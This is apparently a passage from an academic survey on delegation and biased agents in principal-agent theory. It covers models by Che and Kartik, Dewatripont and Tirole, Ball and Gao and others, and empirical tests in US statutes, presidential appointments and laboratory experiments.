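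The principal must also be willing to change her mind. If she tends to dismiss results that contradict her, an adviser with very different views expects her to ignore most of what he finds, so he works less. A fully rational principal has the same problem if she doesn't know whether the adviser is competent, because she may take a surprising result as a sign that he is not. Che and Kartik conclude that in both cases she should choose an adviser who disagrees with her more moderately. They predict smaller differences of opinion between leaders and advisers in fields where expertise is less well established.

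A more basic objection is that people who know each other's beliefs might not keep disagreeing. If Congress thought the EPA expected t to be 1 because the EPA had information that Congress lacked, Congress would raise its own estimate before any study. Che and Kartik assume that the disagreement doesn't come from private information, and that each side keeps its own estimate despite knowing the other's. They think such open disagreement is common in practice, and sometimes more plausible than a difference in basic goals. They cite disputes over how serious global warming is.

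Their evidence about effort is weak. In a simple regression, they found that majority opinions of the US Supreme Court tend to be longer when more justices dissent. Disagreement may make judges work harder to persuade, but divided cases could also need longer opinions because they are more difficult.

### Why delegation removes the incentive

If Congress gave the EPA the decision, the agency would no longer have to persuade anyone. With a study, it would choose the limit it wanted, and its expected loss would fall from 0.75 to 0.5. Without one, it would set the limit at 1, the value it expects to be right, and its loss would fall from 2 to 1. Because delegation reduces the EPA's loss more when it has no study, a study would be worth only 0.5 to it, the same as to a like-minded adviser. As the last row of the table shows, Congress would then do much worse than if it decided alone.

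In Aghion and Tirole's model, giving a subordinate authority raises his effort, because authority is useless to him unless he is informed. Che and Kartik accept that control over the use of evidence encourages investigation, but they identify an opposing effect they call complacency. When the principal and agent disagree only about the facts, complacency is the larger effect. When they disagree only about goals, and neither can hide a study, the two effects cancel, so the principal loses control by delegating and gets the same effort as before. These results hold when both the principal and the agent can investigate.

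Dessein argued for delegation when the principal can't check the agent's information. Here she can check the agent's evidence, so she can use it without giving up the decision. If she can also choose her adviser, she does better to keep the decision and pick someone who disagrees with her slightly than to delegate to anyone, even if the adviser can hide what he finds.

### Two opposed advocates

Many criminal courts rely on a prosecutor and a defense lawyer rather than one impartial investigator who looks for evidence on both sides. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) explains this choice by the difficulty of paying one person to argue against himself. *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) describes the model as one in which a principal can choose policy A, policy B or the status quo. She wants a policy if there is evidence only for that policy, and the status quo if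 there is evidence for both or neither. The evidence is genuine and she can understand it, but she can't write a contract that pays for it, so she can only tie payment to her decision.

Suppose searching for evidence on each side costs 1 and succeeds with probability 0.4. The principal offers one investigator a reward if she departs from the status quo. Rewarding him for the status quo wouldn't help, because he could earn that reward by doing nothing. If he searches one side, he earns the reward with probability 0.4. If he searches both, the probability rises only to 0.48, because evidence he finds on the second side may cancel what he found on the first. He will search both only if the reward is at least 12.5, which gives him an expected payment of 6 for work that costs him 2.

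Two advocates cost less than a single investigator. The principal assigns each advocate one side and pays them if the decision favors that side, which happens with probability 0.24 for each. A reward of about 4.17 is enough to make each advocate investigate, and the expected payments total 2, exactly the cost of the work. If the chance of finding evidence on each side were 0.5 or more, no reward of this kind would make a single investigator look at both sides, but two advocates would still do so.

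These advocates don't need views of their own, because the principal creates their bias through the way she pays them, and so she knows exactly what it is. People who already care about one side may accept less pay. *Partisan Advocates* finds that partisan agents cost less to hire than impartial ones, especially when they work as advocates. In the example, someone who valued a victory for his side at 4.17 would do the work without pay.

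Beniers and colleagues found that the principal may have to overpay advocates when both can search more than once. If one finds evidence early, the other can at best restore the status quo, so he gives up unless the principal rewards that outcome too. But then each can sometimes earn a reward without working. If evidence exists on each side with probability 0.8 and each search finds it half the time, two rounds of searching cost each advocate 1.6 on average, but the principal has to pay each of them 3. She can avoid the overpayment by letting one advocate search first and setting the other's reward after she sees the results, but then she gets a slower decision or less information. They compare this sequence to government budgeting, where spending ministries first argue for more money and the finance ministry then argues for cuts.

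The assumption that advocates can't hide evidence makes their job easier. When they can hide it, opposed advocates can each reveal what the other hides, but only if they tend to have the same information. A defense lawyer who has never seen a document can't reveal that the prosecutor is hiding it. According to *On the Optimality of Diverse Expert Panels in Persuasion Games*, by Bhattacharya, Goltsman and Mukherjee, a panel of experts with opposed aims is best only if one expert being informed is correlated strongly enough with another being informed.

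### When a contrarian is the better adviser

Evans and Reiche (2023), in *When Is a Contrarian Adviser Optimal?*, compare a contrarian adviser, who is biased against the decision the principal would make without advice, with a conformist, who is biased towards it. In Calvert's example, the conformist was more useful. Evans and Reiche find that the contrarian is better if advisers can acquire only coarse information, because he acquires more of it on average.

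The choice between A and B, with a prior of 0.7, shows why effort can reverse Calvert's ranking. Suppose an adviser gains 1 if the principal makes the right choice and another 0.5 if she chooses the policy he favors. Without advice, she chooses A. An investigation would show both of them which policy is right.

| Adviser | Payoff without the investigation | Payoff with it | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
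| Favors A (conformist) | 1.20 | 1.35 | 0.15 |
| Neutral | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| Favors B (contrarian) | 0.70 | 1.15 | 0.45 |

The conformist risks losing a decision he already likes, while the contrarian can only gain. Che and Kartik describe a similar result by Gerardi and Yariv, who find that the best juror is typically extremely biased against the decision-maker's initial view. They point out that this depends on having only two options. With a range of policies, new evidence could also move the decision-maker further from what the contrarian wants.

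Evans and Reiche also favor the contrarian when evidence is verifiable, because he has less reason to hide evidence he dislikes. If the bonus in the example were 1.5 instead of 0.5, a conformist who found that B was right would say nothing and let her choose A. A contrarian who found that A was right would gain nothing by hiding it, since she would choose A anyway.

If the adviser already knows the state, or can easily learn it precisely, the better adviser depends on the principal's initial beliefs. Evans and Reiche show that, when these beliefs are symmetric, she should choose the conformist if the state is most likely to lie near the middle of its range, and the contrarian if it is most likely to lie near either of two values on opposite sides of the middle. For example, a principal may want to approve only projects with a positive net benefit, and without advice would approve any project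 because the average benefit is 1. A conformist wrongly recommends some projects with benefits just below zero, and a contrarian wrongly rejects some with benefits just above it. If most projects have benefits close to 1, more of them lie just above zero than just below it, so the contrarian makes more mistakes. If most have benefits near −1 or near 3, more lie just below zero, so the conformist makes more mistakes.

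## When a biased delegate learns more than an ally

In Che and Kartik's pollution example, an EPA that made the decision itself gained no more from a study than a like-minded agency would. An agent who has nobody to persuade gains from learning only because he is unsure, and the two agencies were equally unsure of the results, although they expected different ones. A principal who delegates a decision might therefore do better with an agent who is less certain than she is.

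### An agent with more doubts than the principal

*Optimally Biased Expertise*, by Ilinov, Matveenko, Senkov and Starkov, examines this choice. A president must appoint a minister to choose between two policies, L and R. The right policy is worth 1 to everyone, and the wrong one is worth nothing. The president thinks R is right with probability 0.8. The minister can find out for certain, but doing so reduces his payoff by 0.3 and leaves hers unchanged.

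A minister who agrees with the president would choose R without investigating and expect to be right 80% of the time. Learning is worth only 0.2 to him, so he doesn't learn. A minister who gives R a probability of 0.6 gains 0.4 from learning, so he does learn, and the president gets the right policy every time.

Any minister whose probability for R lies between 0.3 and 0.7 would investigate, including some who lean towards L. Their leaning does no harm because they learn which policy is right. If learning cost more than 0.5, nobody would investigate, and a minister who leaned towards L would choose L, which the president thinks has a four-in-five chance of being wrong.

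Investigations rarely settle a question completely. In the full model, the agent chooses how much to learn and what to learn about, at a cost proportional to the uncertainty he expects to remove. With two options, every agent who investigates ends up with the same level of confidence in whichever option he chooses. Suppose that level is 90%. A minister who starts out 80% confident that R is right needs only a little evidence to choose R but a lot to choose L, so he misses many of the cases where L is right.

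| Minister's initial probability for R | Chooses correctly when R is right | Chooses correctly when L is right | President's estimate of his overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 98% | 56% | 90% |
| 0.67 | 96% | 79% | 92% |
| 0.50 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 0.30 | 75% | 96% | 79% |

The minister with no leaning is exactly as good for her as the one who agrees with her. He learns more, but he looks equally hard for both kinds of mistake, even though she thinks R is four times as likely to be right. The best minister for her leans toward R, but less than she does. The last minister in the table also investigates, but she would do better to choose R herself, without any advice, than to rely on him.

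If p is the president's probability for R and μ is the minister's, the overall accuracy in the table is

0.1125 × [10 − p/μ − (1 − p)/(1 − μ)].

It is highest when

μ = √p / (√p + √(1 − p)),

which is 2/3 when p is 0.8 and about 0.60 when p is 0.7. A different cost of learning would change the numbers 0.1125 and 10 but not the best μ. She may therefore prefer a minister who learns nothing. If learning were so costly that a minister without a leaning ended up right only 65% of the time, he would still investigate. A minister at 2/3 would simply choose R, and she would expect him to be right 80% of the time.

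With more than two options, the same square-root rule applies to each pair. If the principal thinks one option is 16 times as likely to be right as another, her best agent thinks it is four times as likely. He also considers at least as many options as an agent who agreed with her would.

A difference in preferences can have the same effect as a difference in beliefs. A minister who agreed that R was right with probability 0.8, but valued choosing L at about 0.25 whatever the facts, would make the same decisions as the minister who puts that probability at 2/3. Ilinov and colleagues prove that the two kinds of difference are interchangeable when an agent cares only about picking the right option, though not for every kind of payoff. They also find that forbidding options never helps in this setting. Szalay's principal could ban a compromise, but here every option is right in some state.

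### A gap around the agent's first choice

Szalay's ban makes an unbiased agent learn by taking away the policy he would choose if he stayed ignorant. But if his investigation fails, the ban hurts the principal as much as it hurts him, because the banned policy was her first choice too. Ball and Gao show that the ban hurts her less when the agent is biased.

Suppose ω is uniform between −1/2 and 1/2, and the earlier ban on policies between −0.1 and 0.1 leads an unbiased agent to learn ω 70% of the time. When he fails to learn it, he has to choose −0.1 or 0.1.

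If the principal instead uses an agent with a bias of 0.03, she can shift the gap to run from −0.07 to 0.13. Without knowing ω, this agent would like to choose 0.03. Both ends of the gap are 0.1 away from that, so he has the same reason to learn as the unbiased agent did. If he fails to learn ω, he is indifferent between the two ends, and Ball and Gao assume that he picks the one the principal prefers. That is −0.07, which is only 0.07 away from her first choice.

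If e is the chance of learning ω and g is half the width of the gap, replacing an unbiased agent with one who has a bias of b changes the principal's loss by

b² − 2(1 − e)gb.

The first term is her loss from drift, and the second is the reduction in her loss when the agent fails. When b is very small, the first term is much smaller than the second, so some bias always helps if there is a gap to begin with. The best bias is (1 − e)g, or 0.03 in this example, which lowers her loss from 0.0285 to 0.0276. At a bias of 0.06 her loss is back to 0.0285, and at 0.1 it is 0.0325.

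The principal can do better still by also capping how strict a policy the agent can choose, which limits the effect of his bias when he learns ω. She sets this cap higher than she would for an agent who already knew ω, because the agent gains more from learning ω if he has more freedom to act on it. Ball and Gao prove that, for any positive bias up to 0.25, the best set of permitted policies has both a cap and a gap around the policy the agent initially favors.

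With a larger bias, a cap alone is often best, since it already rules out what an ignorant agent would choose. But if learning is very costly, the principal may also allow one isolated policy so strict that she and the agent agree it is excessive in every state. An ignorant agent won't choose it. An agent who learns that the air is extremely dirty will, because it is closer to what he wants than anything the cap allows. Having this option makes learning more valuable.

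Ball and Gao prove that a small bias beats none if effort responds strongly enough to incentives. Let e₀ be the chance that an unbiased agent with complete freedom would learn ω, and let c(e) be the cost of learning it with probability e. Their condition, which applies to squared losses and a symmetric distribution of ω, is

c′(e₀)/c″(e₀) > 1 − e₀.

The left side measures how much a proportional increase in the value of learning raises the agent's chance of success. If e₀ is 0.7, making knowledge 1% more valuable has to raise that chance by more than 0.3 percentage points. In the paper's main example, the condition holds if the unbiased agent would succeed more than about 63% of the time without a gap. When it holds, the principal would want a gap even with an unbiased agent, so there is already a punishment that bias can make less harmful to the principal. The proof doesn't show whether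 a small bias also helps when the condition fails.

The useful bias in that example never exceeds about 0.045, while delegating to an agent who already knows ω is worthwhile up to a bias of 0.5. The gain from using a biased agent is also small. At a cost of learning near where the gain is largest, the best bias is about 0.036. Ball and Gao calculate that the principal gains as much from having this agent instead of an unbiased one as she would from removing a bias of 0.027 from an informed agent. This gain is about 0.0007, less than 1% of her loss from deciding alone.

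To get even this, she needs to know the agent's bias precisely and, as with Szalay's ban, keep to the gap after he fails.

### An overseer who rejects careless work

An agency may also put effort into carrying out a policy well, by training inspectors or building a reliable monitoring network. In *Political Agency, Oversight, and Bias*, Turner (2019) considers an agency that can make such investments while an overseer watches what it does. He finds that when oversight strengthens the incentive to invest, the principal benefits from an agency whose bias is opposite to the overseer's.

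Suppose a court shares Congress's ideal point of 0 and can strike down the EPA's rules. If the agency runs a program carelessly, the outcome averages the agency's own ideal point, with a variance of 0.25. Careful preparation reduces the variance to 0.05 but requires effort that subtracts 0.3 from the agency's payoff. If the court strikes the rule down, the outcome averages 0 with a variance of 0.3.

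An unbiased agency can prepare its program carelessly and still have the court accept it. The court expects a loss of 0.25 if it lets the careless program stand and 0.3 if it doesn't, so the program stands. Careful preparation would reduce the agency's loss by only 0.2, which isn't enough to justify the effort.

With a bias of 0.25, a careless program would give the court a loss of about 0.31, so the court would strike it down. The agency would then lose about 0.36, because the outcome would be unpredictable and far from what it wants. A careful program survives review and leaves the agency with a loss of 0.05. Careful preparation therefore reduces the agency's loss by about 0.31, just enough to make it invest. Congress's loss is 0.11, compared with 0.25 with the unbiased agency.

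The bias helps only because the court trusts a biased agency less. Without the court, careful preparation would be worth 0.2 to the agency whatever its bias, and Congress would get careless programs and policy drift as well. The incentive depends on the agency's distance from the court, not from Congress. If the court's ideal point were −0.1, an agency with a bias of 0.15 would invest just as readily, and Congress's loss would fall to about 0.07. An agency that shared the court's bias of −0.1 would face no threat and would be careless.

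### Officials who favor or distrust their clients

In the spatial model, bias is a preference about policy, but officials who decide individual cases may care about the person in front of them. Prendergast (2007), in *The Motivation and Bias of Bureaucrats*, argues that some agencies should hire people more sympathetic to clients than their principal is, and others should hire people more hostile.

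An earlier draft, *The Motivation and Bias of Bureaucrats* (2004), models an official who decides whether a client gets a benefit, such as an operation or a visa. The principal wants the benefit to go only to those who should have it. The harder the official works, the less often she wrongly grants or wrongly denies it. It is hard to reward her for accuracy, so her effort depends largely on how much she cares what happens to the client. Sympathy makes her work harder if accurate decisions are good for clients on average, while hostility makes her work harder if accurate decisions are bad for them.

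Let B₁ be what a deserving client gains from getting the benefit, and B₀ what an undeserving client gains from being refused. B₀ is negative if he wants the benefit anyway. Let q₁ be the chance that someone corrects a wrongful refusal, and q₀ the chance that someone corrects a wrongful approval. A sympathetic official works harder than a hostile one if

B₁(1 − q₁) + B₀(1 − q₀) > 0.

The table applies this condition to some invented numbers. For the tax audit and the traffic fine, the benefit is being left alone.

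| Decision | B₁ | B₀ | q₁ | q₀ | Sum | Official who works harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart surgery | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.80 | Sympathetic |
| Tax audit | 1 | −1.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.45 | Hostile |
| Traffic fine, with effective complaints | 1 | −1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.40 | Hostile |
| Welfare payment, with effective complaints | 1.5 | −1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.15 | Hostile |
| Medical test, where patients can't spot errors | 1.5 | −1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.45 | Sympathetic |

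Nobody wants heart surgery they don't need, so patients and the principal both want an accurate diagnosis. Tax cheats gain more than honest taxpayers from avoiding an audit, so taxpayers as a group benefit from an inattentive inspector. A traffic fine costs guilty and innocent drivers the same amount, but drivers complain only about mistakes that hurt them. They therefore benefit from an official who makes many errors in both directions, because they get the harmful errors corrected and keep the favorable ones.

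Complaints can therefore change which official the principal should want. A welfare payment matters most to those who really need it, which favors a sympathetic official. But if applicants know their own cases well and can appeal easily, a more skeptical official may work harder. Patients struggle to tell whether a doctor has ordered the wrong test, so sympathy is still useful in medicine.

In this model, the principal should choose the most sympathetic or the most hostile candidate available, not someone slightly biased. This is because the official cannot misreport what she finds, so her bias affects how hard she works but not how she decides. A strong bias would do much more harm if a sympathetic welfare officer could approve people she knew to be ineligible, or if a hostile policeman could invent evidence.

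The draft's evidence comes mostly from descriptions of the people who do these jobs. In one survey it cites, 83% of social workers called service to their clients important, and only 9% mentioned obligations to taxpayers or the general public. Studies of police officers describe them as suspicious and isolated from the public. The pattern fits the theory, but the jobs themselves could produce these attitudes. In a 1997 study that the draft cites as well, Brehm and Gates provide more direct evidence that social workers who put their clients first were more likely to do unpleasant parts of the job, such as taking paperwork home. This supports the case for sympathetic social workers but not for hostile police officers.

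Agencies may also attract the wrong people. If an employer can't observe applicants' attitudes and those attitudes vary enough, the draft predicts that both the most and the least suitable people will apply. For example, someone who strongly opposes deportation might join the immigration service to obstruct it, and would accept low pay to do so. Higher pay makes employees work harder, but it also attracts applicants who care about neither the clients nor the policy.

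### How far from an ally the best agent is

The useful bias is largest in the models where bias does not distort decisions. Prendergast's principal can go to an extreme because the official has to report honestly. In the spatial model, drift limits how far she should go. With full discretion, her loss is b² + (1 − e)σ², as before. Suppose that bias raises the agent's chance of learning, e, by k for each unit of bias. Her best choice is then

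b = kσ²/2.

If σ² is 0.083 and each 0.1 of bias raises the agent's chance of learning by ten percentage points (k = 1), the best bias is about 0.04. For the best bias to be 0.2, each 0.1 of bias would have to raise his chance of learning by 48 percentage points.

The ally principle compares agents who know the same things, and it still holds for such agents in these models. Ball and Gao say that the principal would still most prefer an unbiased agent who could learn the state for free. She accepts an agent at some distance from her own position only when that distance makes the agent learn or prepare more than an ally would, or makes it easier for her to induce learning. Beyond a certain point, more distance harms her. In Ilinov and his coauthors' model, the best agent even agrees with her about which option is more likely to be right.

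The principal can easily choose an agent who is too biased. With k = 1, an agent with a bias of 0.04 reduces her loss by about 0.0017 compared with an ally. If she misjudges him and his bias is really 0.1, her loss is higher than with an ally by about the same amount.

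## Tests of the theory in statutes, agencies and laboratories

Nobody can measure a real agency's bias, b, on the same scale as Congress's uncertainty about the state of the world, so field researchers test the ally principle by comparison. If Congress trusts its allies more, it should write looser laws when the president belongs to the majority party. If presidents want allies, they should give up some competence for loyalty. In a laboratory, the experimenter can set the conflict between principal and agent and observe which principals delegate.

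### American laws since 1947

Epstein and O’Halloran took their 257 laws mostly from a list of important legislation by the political scientist David Mayhew. They scored each law from its summary in *Congressional Quarterly*, a publication that covers Congress. They began with the share of a law's major provisions that let the executive branch decide something. They then reduced this share according to how many of 14 kinds of constraint the law contained, such as spending limits, public hearings or an expiry date. If r is the share of provisions that delegate and k is the number of kinds of constraint, the score is

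discretion = r(1 − k/14).

A law scores 0.15 if 12 of its 40 major provisions delegate authority and it contains seven kinds of constraint. The average score was 0.18. Twenty-five laws scored zero, many of them on taxes and social security, and only nine scored above 0.5, including the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1966 at 0.57.

Divided government lowered the score by 0.04, or about a fifth of the average. The effect is similar with a finer measure of conflict, the share of seats in Congress held by the party opposed to the president. When that share rises from 45 to 55 percent, the predicted score falls by about 0.035. Scores were higher when the committee that reported the law had unusual views for its party, and when it held many hearings, which Epstein and O'Halloran use as a sign that the subject is complex. All three effects were roughly equal in size and in the predicted direction.

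The evidence is weaker than the count of 257 laws suggests, because all laws passed in the same Congress faced the same majorities and a president of the same party, and the data cover only 23 Congresses. Something else about a few of those Congresses could therefore produce much of the pattern. Discretion was highest in the 1960s, for example, when Democrats controlled the whole government for most of the decade and were also founding many new programs. The pattern also has exceptions in both directions. Jimmy Carter received less discretion from a Democratic Congress than the pattern predicts, and Richard Nixon received more in his first term, when the EPA got its broad mandate over air pollution.

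The score also gives every provision and every constraint the same weight. Permission to choose a form's layout counts as much as permission to set a pollution limit, and a duty to hold a hearing counts as much as a spending limit. In the spatial model, only some of these would change D, the range of policies open to the agency.

Later work on Congress suggests the same. *Legislative Capacity & Administrative Power Under Divided Polarization* (Farhang 2021) describes how legislators facing an ideologically distant president design the substance and implementation of their laws to get around his opposition.

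### Counting words in the American states

Comparing states lets researchers study factors that hardly vary within Congress, such as legislators' pay. Huber, Shipan and Pfahler (2001), in *Legislatures and Statutory Control of Bureaucracy*, counted the new words that 48 states enacted in 1995 and 1996 on medical care under Medicaid, the health program for people with low incomes. Costs were rising everywhere and national health reform had just failed, so all the states had reason to legislate at the same time. South Dakota added 216 words and California added 277,496, while the average was 24,681. Huber and colleagues take more words to mean less discretion for the state's health agency.

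They argue that legislators who want to limit an agency will not always write detailed law to do it. Poorly paid legislators usually have other jobs and may lack the time and knowledge to write such law. If different parties control the two chambers, the chamber allied with the governor will resist limits on his agencies. And a legislature that can veto an agency's rules later has less need to put details in the law.

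Their main results come from 38 states outside the South. Compared with a state where one party controls everything, a legislature whose two chambers both oppose the governor writes this many extra words:

−24,854 + 2.25 × (legislators' annual pay in dollars).

A power to veto agency rules subtracts another 25,520. The table applies their estimates to three levels of pay.

| Legislators' pay | Both chambers oppose the governor | Same, with a veto over agency rules | Chambers split between the parties |
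|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | −2,400 | −27,900 | −14,900 |
| $20,000 | 20,100 | −5,400 | −9,800 |
| $40,000 | 65,100 | 39,600 | 400 |

Conflict therefore produces longer laws only where legislators earn more than about $11,000, which was true in 29 of the 48 states. A poorly paid legislature may give a hostile agency wide discretion because it can't write a more detailed law, not because it trusts the agency.

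The negative numbers in the table are a problem because conflict should make little difference where legislators can't write detailed laws. The estimates imply that it reduces the number of words written, in one case by more than the average state wrote. Huber and colleagues fitted straight lines to data from a few dozen states, so the direction of their results is more believable than the exact sizes.

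They also found no support for their argument within the South. They suggest that because southern Democrats were conservative, a Democratic legislature and a Republican governor might not have disagreed much. This is plausible, but it shows how much the test depends on party as a measure of preferences. Statutes were also no shorter where the health agency's head earned a higher salary, which Huber and colleagues used as a sign of the agency's professionalism. If salary tracks expertise, the theory predicts that legislatures would have given those agencies more discretion.

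### What word counts and party labels miss

A few words can be enough to limit discretion. Epstein and O'Halloran point out that if Congress had written a benzene limit of one part per million into the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, the secretary of labor would have had almost no choice. Statutes can also be long without constraining an agency much. California's total was so high partly because the state passes many laws for individual counties. A legislature that changes more policy will also write more words, whatever it thinks of the agency. Huber and colleagues tried to allow for this by including each state's Medicaid spending and recent changes in party control.

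Their best defense of word counts is a comparison of two bills on managed care. Alaska used just over 600 words to tell its health department to set up at least two pilot projects and left most of the design to the department. Massachusetts used more than 3,000 words on similar projects and specified who had to enroll, who could be refused and where clinics should be. Length is a reasonable guide to detail when laws have the same purpose, but it is less reliable when researchers add up laws with different purposes.

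Huber and Shipan's book *Deliberate Discretion* (2002) extends the comparison to other democracies. For instance, Ireland passed a precise law on sexual harassment, while Germany passed an ambiguous one. In a parliamentary system, the cabinet usually depends on the legislature's support, so "divided government" doesn't identify conflict between the two. Huber and colleagues suggest checking instead whether the cabinet has a majority, since conflict should be greater under a minority government.

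According to Wikisum's *Huber and Shipan deliberate discretion*, a set of anonymous student notes on the book, longer statutes generally contain more language about what to do than about procedure, and procedural language is even rarer in Europe. If so, word counts and Epstein and O'Halloran's score measure somewhat different things, because many of the 14 constraints in the score are procedures. Both measures still show less discretion when the branches disagree, which is somewhat reassuring.

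Both studies, however, infer the agency's preferences from the party of the president or governor. Random errors in this measure would make the effect of conflict look smaller than it is. But party control also affects what kinds of law a legislature passes, and this could make the effect look larger. The measure may also miss a conflict described in Jo's model, where an agency with a loyal head and a hostile staff may still have preferences far from the legislature's.

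Researchers can instead ask experts how much discretion an office has. *Where Is Presidential Power* takes this approach and argues that important questions about presidential discretion remain untested because discretion is so hard to measure. Expert ratings can cover vague laws and informal understandings that a word count would miss. But experts who have learned that presidents get more discretion in foreign affairs may rate it higher there for that reason, in which case the ratings would partly reflect the theory they are supposed to test.

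### Loyalty and competence in appointments

The ally principle compares agents with equal knowledge, so a president who appoints a competent stranger over an incompetent friend does not violate it. If σ² is 0.083 and the agent has full discretion, an agent with a bias of 0.1 is worth choosing over a perfect ally if he is at least 12 percentage points more likely to know the state. Going from a bias of 0.1 to 0.2 requires another 36 points, and going from 0.3 to 0.4 requires 84. The model therefore predicts that presidents will readily give up a little loyalty for competence, but rarely a lot.

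The political scientists George Krause and Anne Joseph O'Connell studied the Senate-confirmed leaders of 39 federal agencies from Jimmy Carter's presidency through George W. Bush's, with 1,372 observations. They used biographical facts available before each nomination to estimate each leader's loyalty to the president, managerial skill and policy expertise. They then examined how presidents' choices changed with time in office.

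According to Krause, experienced presidents compensate better for uncertainty about what an appointee will be like and rely less on balancing one appointee's traits against another's within the same agency. Lindsey Gailmard's *Reputation and Accountability* (2024) quotes an example of such balancing, the "rule of three" that James Watt, Ronald Reagan's first interior secretary, used for lower-level appointments. Two of the three appointees in each subunit needed knowledge of the work. The third needed no technical skill, because his job was to remind the others why the president had appointed them.

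Krause also reports that experienced presidents who disagree with Congress over policy respond more by accepting less competent appointees than by seeking more loyal ones. In a model with one principal, accepting less competence would only hurt the president. It could make sense if Congress can also direct the agency, because a competent agency might then serve Congress's aims as well as the president's.

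The results show that presidents weigh loyalty against competence, but not whether they trade one for the other at the rate that is optimal in the model. The estimated traits and policy outcomes aren't measured in a common unit, so nobody can tell whether a given gain in loyalty justified the loss of competence. The data also cover only the people presidents appointed. A president who chose someone of average loyalty might have turned down a closer ally, or might not have found one who would take the job and could win Senate confirmation.

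A president can sometimes keep control by deliberately choosing a less loyal appointee. In one of Lindsey Gailmard's models, an appointee who knows little may refuse to let better-informed career officials decide, because deferring to them would reveal his ignorance and might cost him his job. Inexpert appointees who share the president's views are the most tempted to do this. If the president appoints someone with different views, she will sometimes dismiss him even if he proves to be an expert, so he has less to gain by pretending to be one. This is a theoretical argument rather than a test, but it implies that counting loyal and disloyal appointees can't settle whether presidents follow their interests.

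### Principals who keep control at a loss

In the laboratory, the experimenter knows everyone's payoffs and so can tell when a principal ought to delegate. In *The Lure of Authority*, Fehr, Herz and Wilkening (2013) turned Aghion and Tirole's model into a card game. Their 504 participants, mostly students in Zurich, played in pairs. In the main treatments, they played ten rounds and changed partners each round.

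The principal and agent had to choose one of 36 cards. One card lay face up and was worth 10 points to each player. Of the 35 hidden cards, one was worth 40 points to the principal, another was worth 40 to the agent, and the rest were worth nothing. The principal first chose whether to keep the right to decide or give it to the agent. Each player then chose a chance e of seeing all the cards, at a cost of 25e² points. The player without the right to decide could only recommend a card.

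Fehr and colleagues varied bias directly by changing how much each player earned from the other's favorite card. The table shows the model's predictions for each version, assuming players care only about their expected points.

| Agent's favorite card, value to principal | Principal's favorite card, value to agent | Principal's expected points if she keeps control | If she delegates | Agent's search without and with control |
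|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 35 | 20.1 | 17.2 | 25%, 45% |
| 20 | 20 | 20.1 | 17.3 | 25%, 55% |
| 35 | 35 | 23.3 | 24.0 | 35%, 45% |
| 35 | 20 | 23.3 | 25.6 | 35%, 55% |

The model's main comparative predictions held, including those about how behavior changes with the conflict of interest. But principals kept control too often, delegating only about 40 percent of the time when delegation would have benefited them.

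The predicted advantage of delegating in the third row is only 0.7 points, perhaps too small to notice, but the advantage was larger in practice because players with the right to decide searched more than the model predicts. If an agent in that row searched at 65 percent instead of 45, and nothing else changed, the principal would gain 3.6 points by delegating. Fehr and colleagues also asked principals how hard they expected the agents to search. The answers implied that the principals should usually have delegated, so they were not simply pessimistic about their agents.

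The principals seem to have disliked being overruled. After delegating, a principal who saw the cards and watched the agent choose his own favorite was less likely to delegate in the next round than one who saw nothing, though both earned the same from the card. In a separate version, the principal never saw the cards after delegating, so the agent could not overrule her better-informed choice. Principals in that version delegated more, even though delegating was less profitable than in the comparison version.

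Fehr and colleagues think fear of regret explains much of this. If a principal delegates and then finds her own favorite card, she knows exactly what she has given up, an experience she avoids by keeping control.

Björn Bartling joined Fehr and Herz in a later experiment that measured more directly how much people value making decisions themselves. In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (2014), principals stated the minimum effort they would require from an agent before delegating to him. At that minimum, a principal should be indifferent between the gamble she faces if she keeps control and the one she faces if she delegates. The experimenters later asked her to value the same two gambles with nobody making a decision. A large majority of participants had required more from the agent than the gambles alone could justify, so they were giving up money to decide for themselves. The method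 assumes that people treat a gamble the same way whether it comes from another person's choice or from chance, so someone who distrusted the agent could appear to value control for its own sake.

Reluctance to delegate is not universal, even among students. In *Authority and Communication in the Laboratory* (2012), Ernest Lai and Wooyoung Lim had uninformed principals make the choice Dessein studied, between delegating a decision to an informed agent and keeping it while hearing the agent's unverifiable advice. Principals almost always kept control when delegation was the worse choice. They delegated more often than not when it was better for both players, but some still kept control. A dislike of being overruled can't easily explain why, because these principals had no information of their own for the agent to ignore.

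### Where the field and the laboratory disagree

Field and laboratory evidence both support the ally principle's claim that principals give more discretion to agents whose preferences are closer to their own. The statutes can't be used to judge whether principals delegate enough, so they don't contradict the laboratory results on that question. An average score of 0.18 might be too low, too high or exactly right for Congress, because nobody knows how biased or well informed the agencies were.

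Congress could therefore have a taste for control that doesn't show up in comparisons of divided and unified government. Suppose the principal loses an extra 0.02 whenever someone else decides. With σ² at 0.083, the largest bias at which she fully delegates falls from 0.29 to about 0.25. She still prefers agents whose preferences are closer to hers and is still more willing to delegate to them, so the comparisons would look much the same.

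Legislators may do the opposite. Critics of delegation have long argued that Congress hands hard choices to agencies so that voters will blame the agencies. Epstein and O'Halloran doubt that this is the main motive, because Congress writes its own detailed laws on contentious subjects such as taxes, social security and the minimum wage. But the principals in Zurich had no voters to answer to and decided alone, while Congress is a large body whose members may not feel personally overruled when an agency ignores a committee's work. The laboratory results probably apply less well to Congress than to a manager deciding whether to trust a subordinate.

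### Whether discretion makes people learn

Gailmard and Patty's claim that discretion causes officials to acquire expertise has the least direct evidence. The best causal evidence comes from the card game, where agents acquire information by searching. In nearly all the main sessions, each agent chose how much to search if the principal kept control and how much to search if she delegated, so Fehr and colleagues could compare the same person with and without authority.

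Authority had a larger effect than the model predicts. Players who could decide searched too much, and 30 to 50 percent of subordinates, depending on the version, did not search at all. Not searching was almost never sensible. In the third row of the table, an agent without control who raised his search from zero to 5 percent would give up 0.06 points and gain about 0.8 on average. Losing authority seems to have discouraged these players more than their reduced influence could justify.

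This supports the general idea that people with a stake in a decision learn more when they control it, but it doesn't test the rest of Gailmard and Patty's theory. The experimenters paid every agent according to which card the pair chose, so all the agents had a reason to care about the decision and none was a slacker. Learning took a moment and benefited the agent in the same round. An official who spends three years learning atmospheric chemistry has to trust that he will keep both his job and his discretion, but no participant faced that risk.

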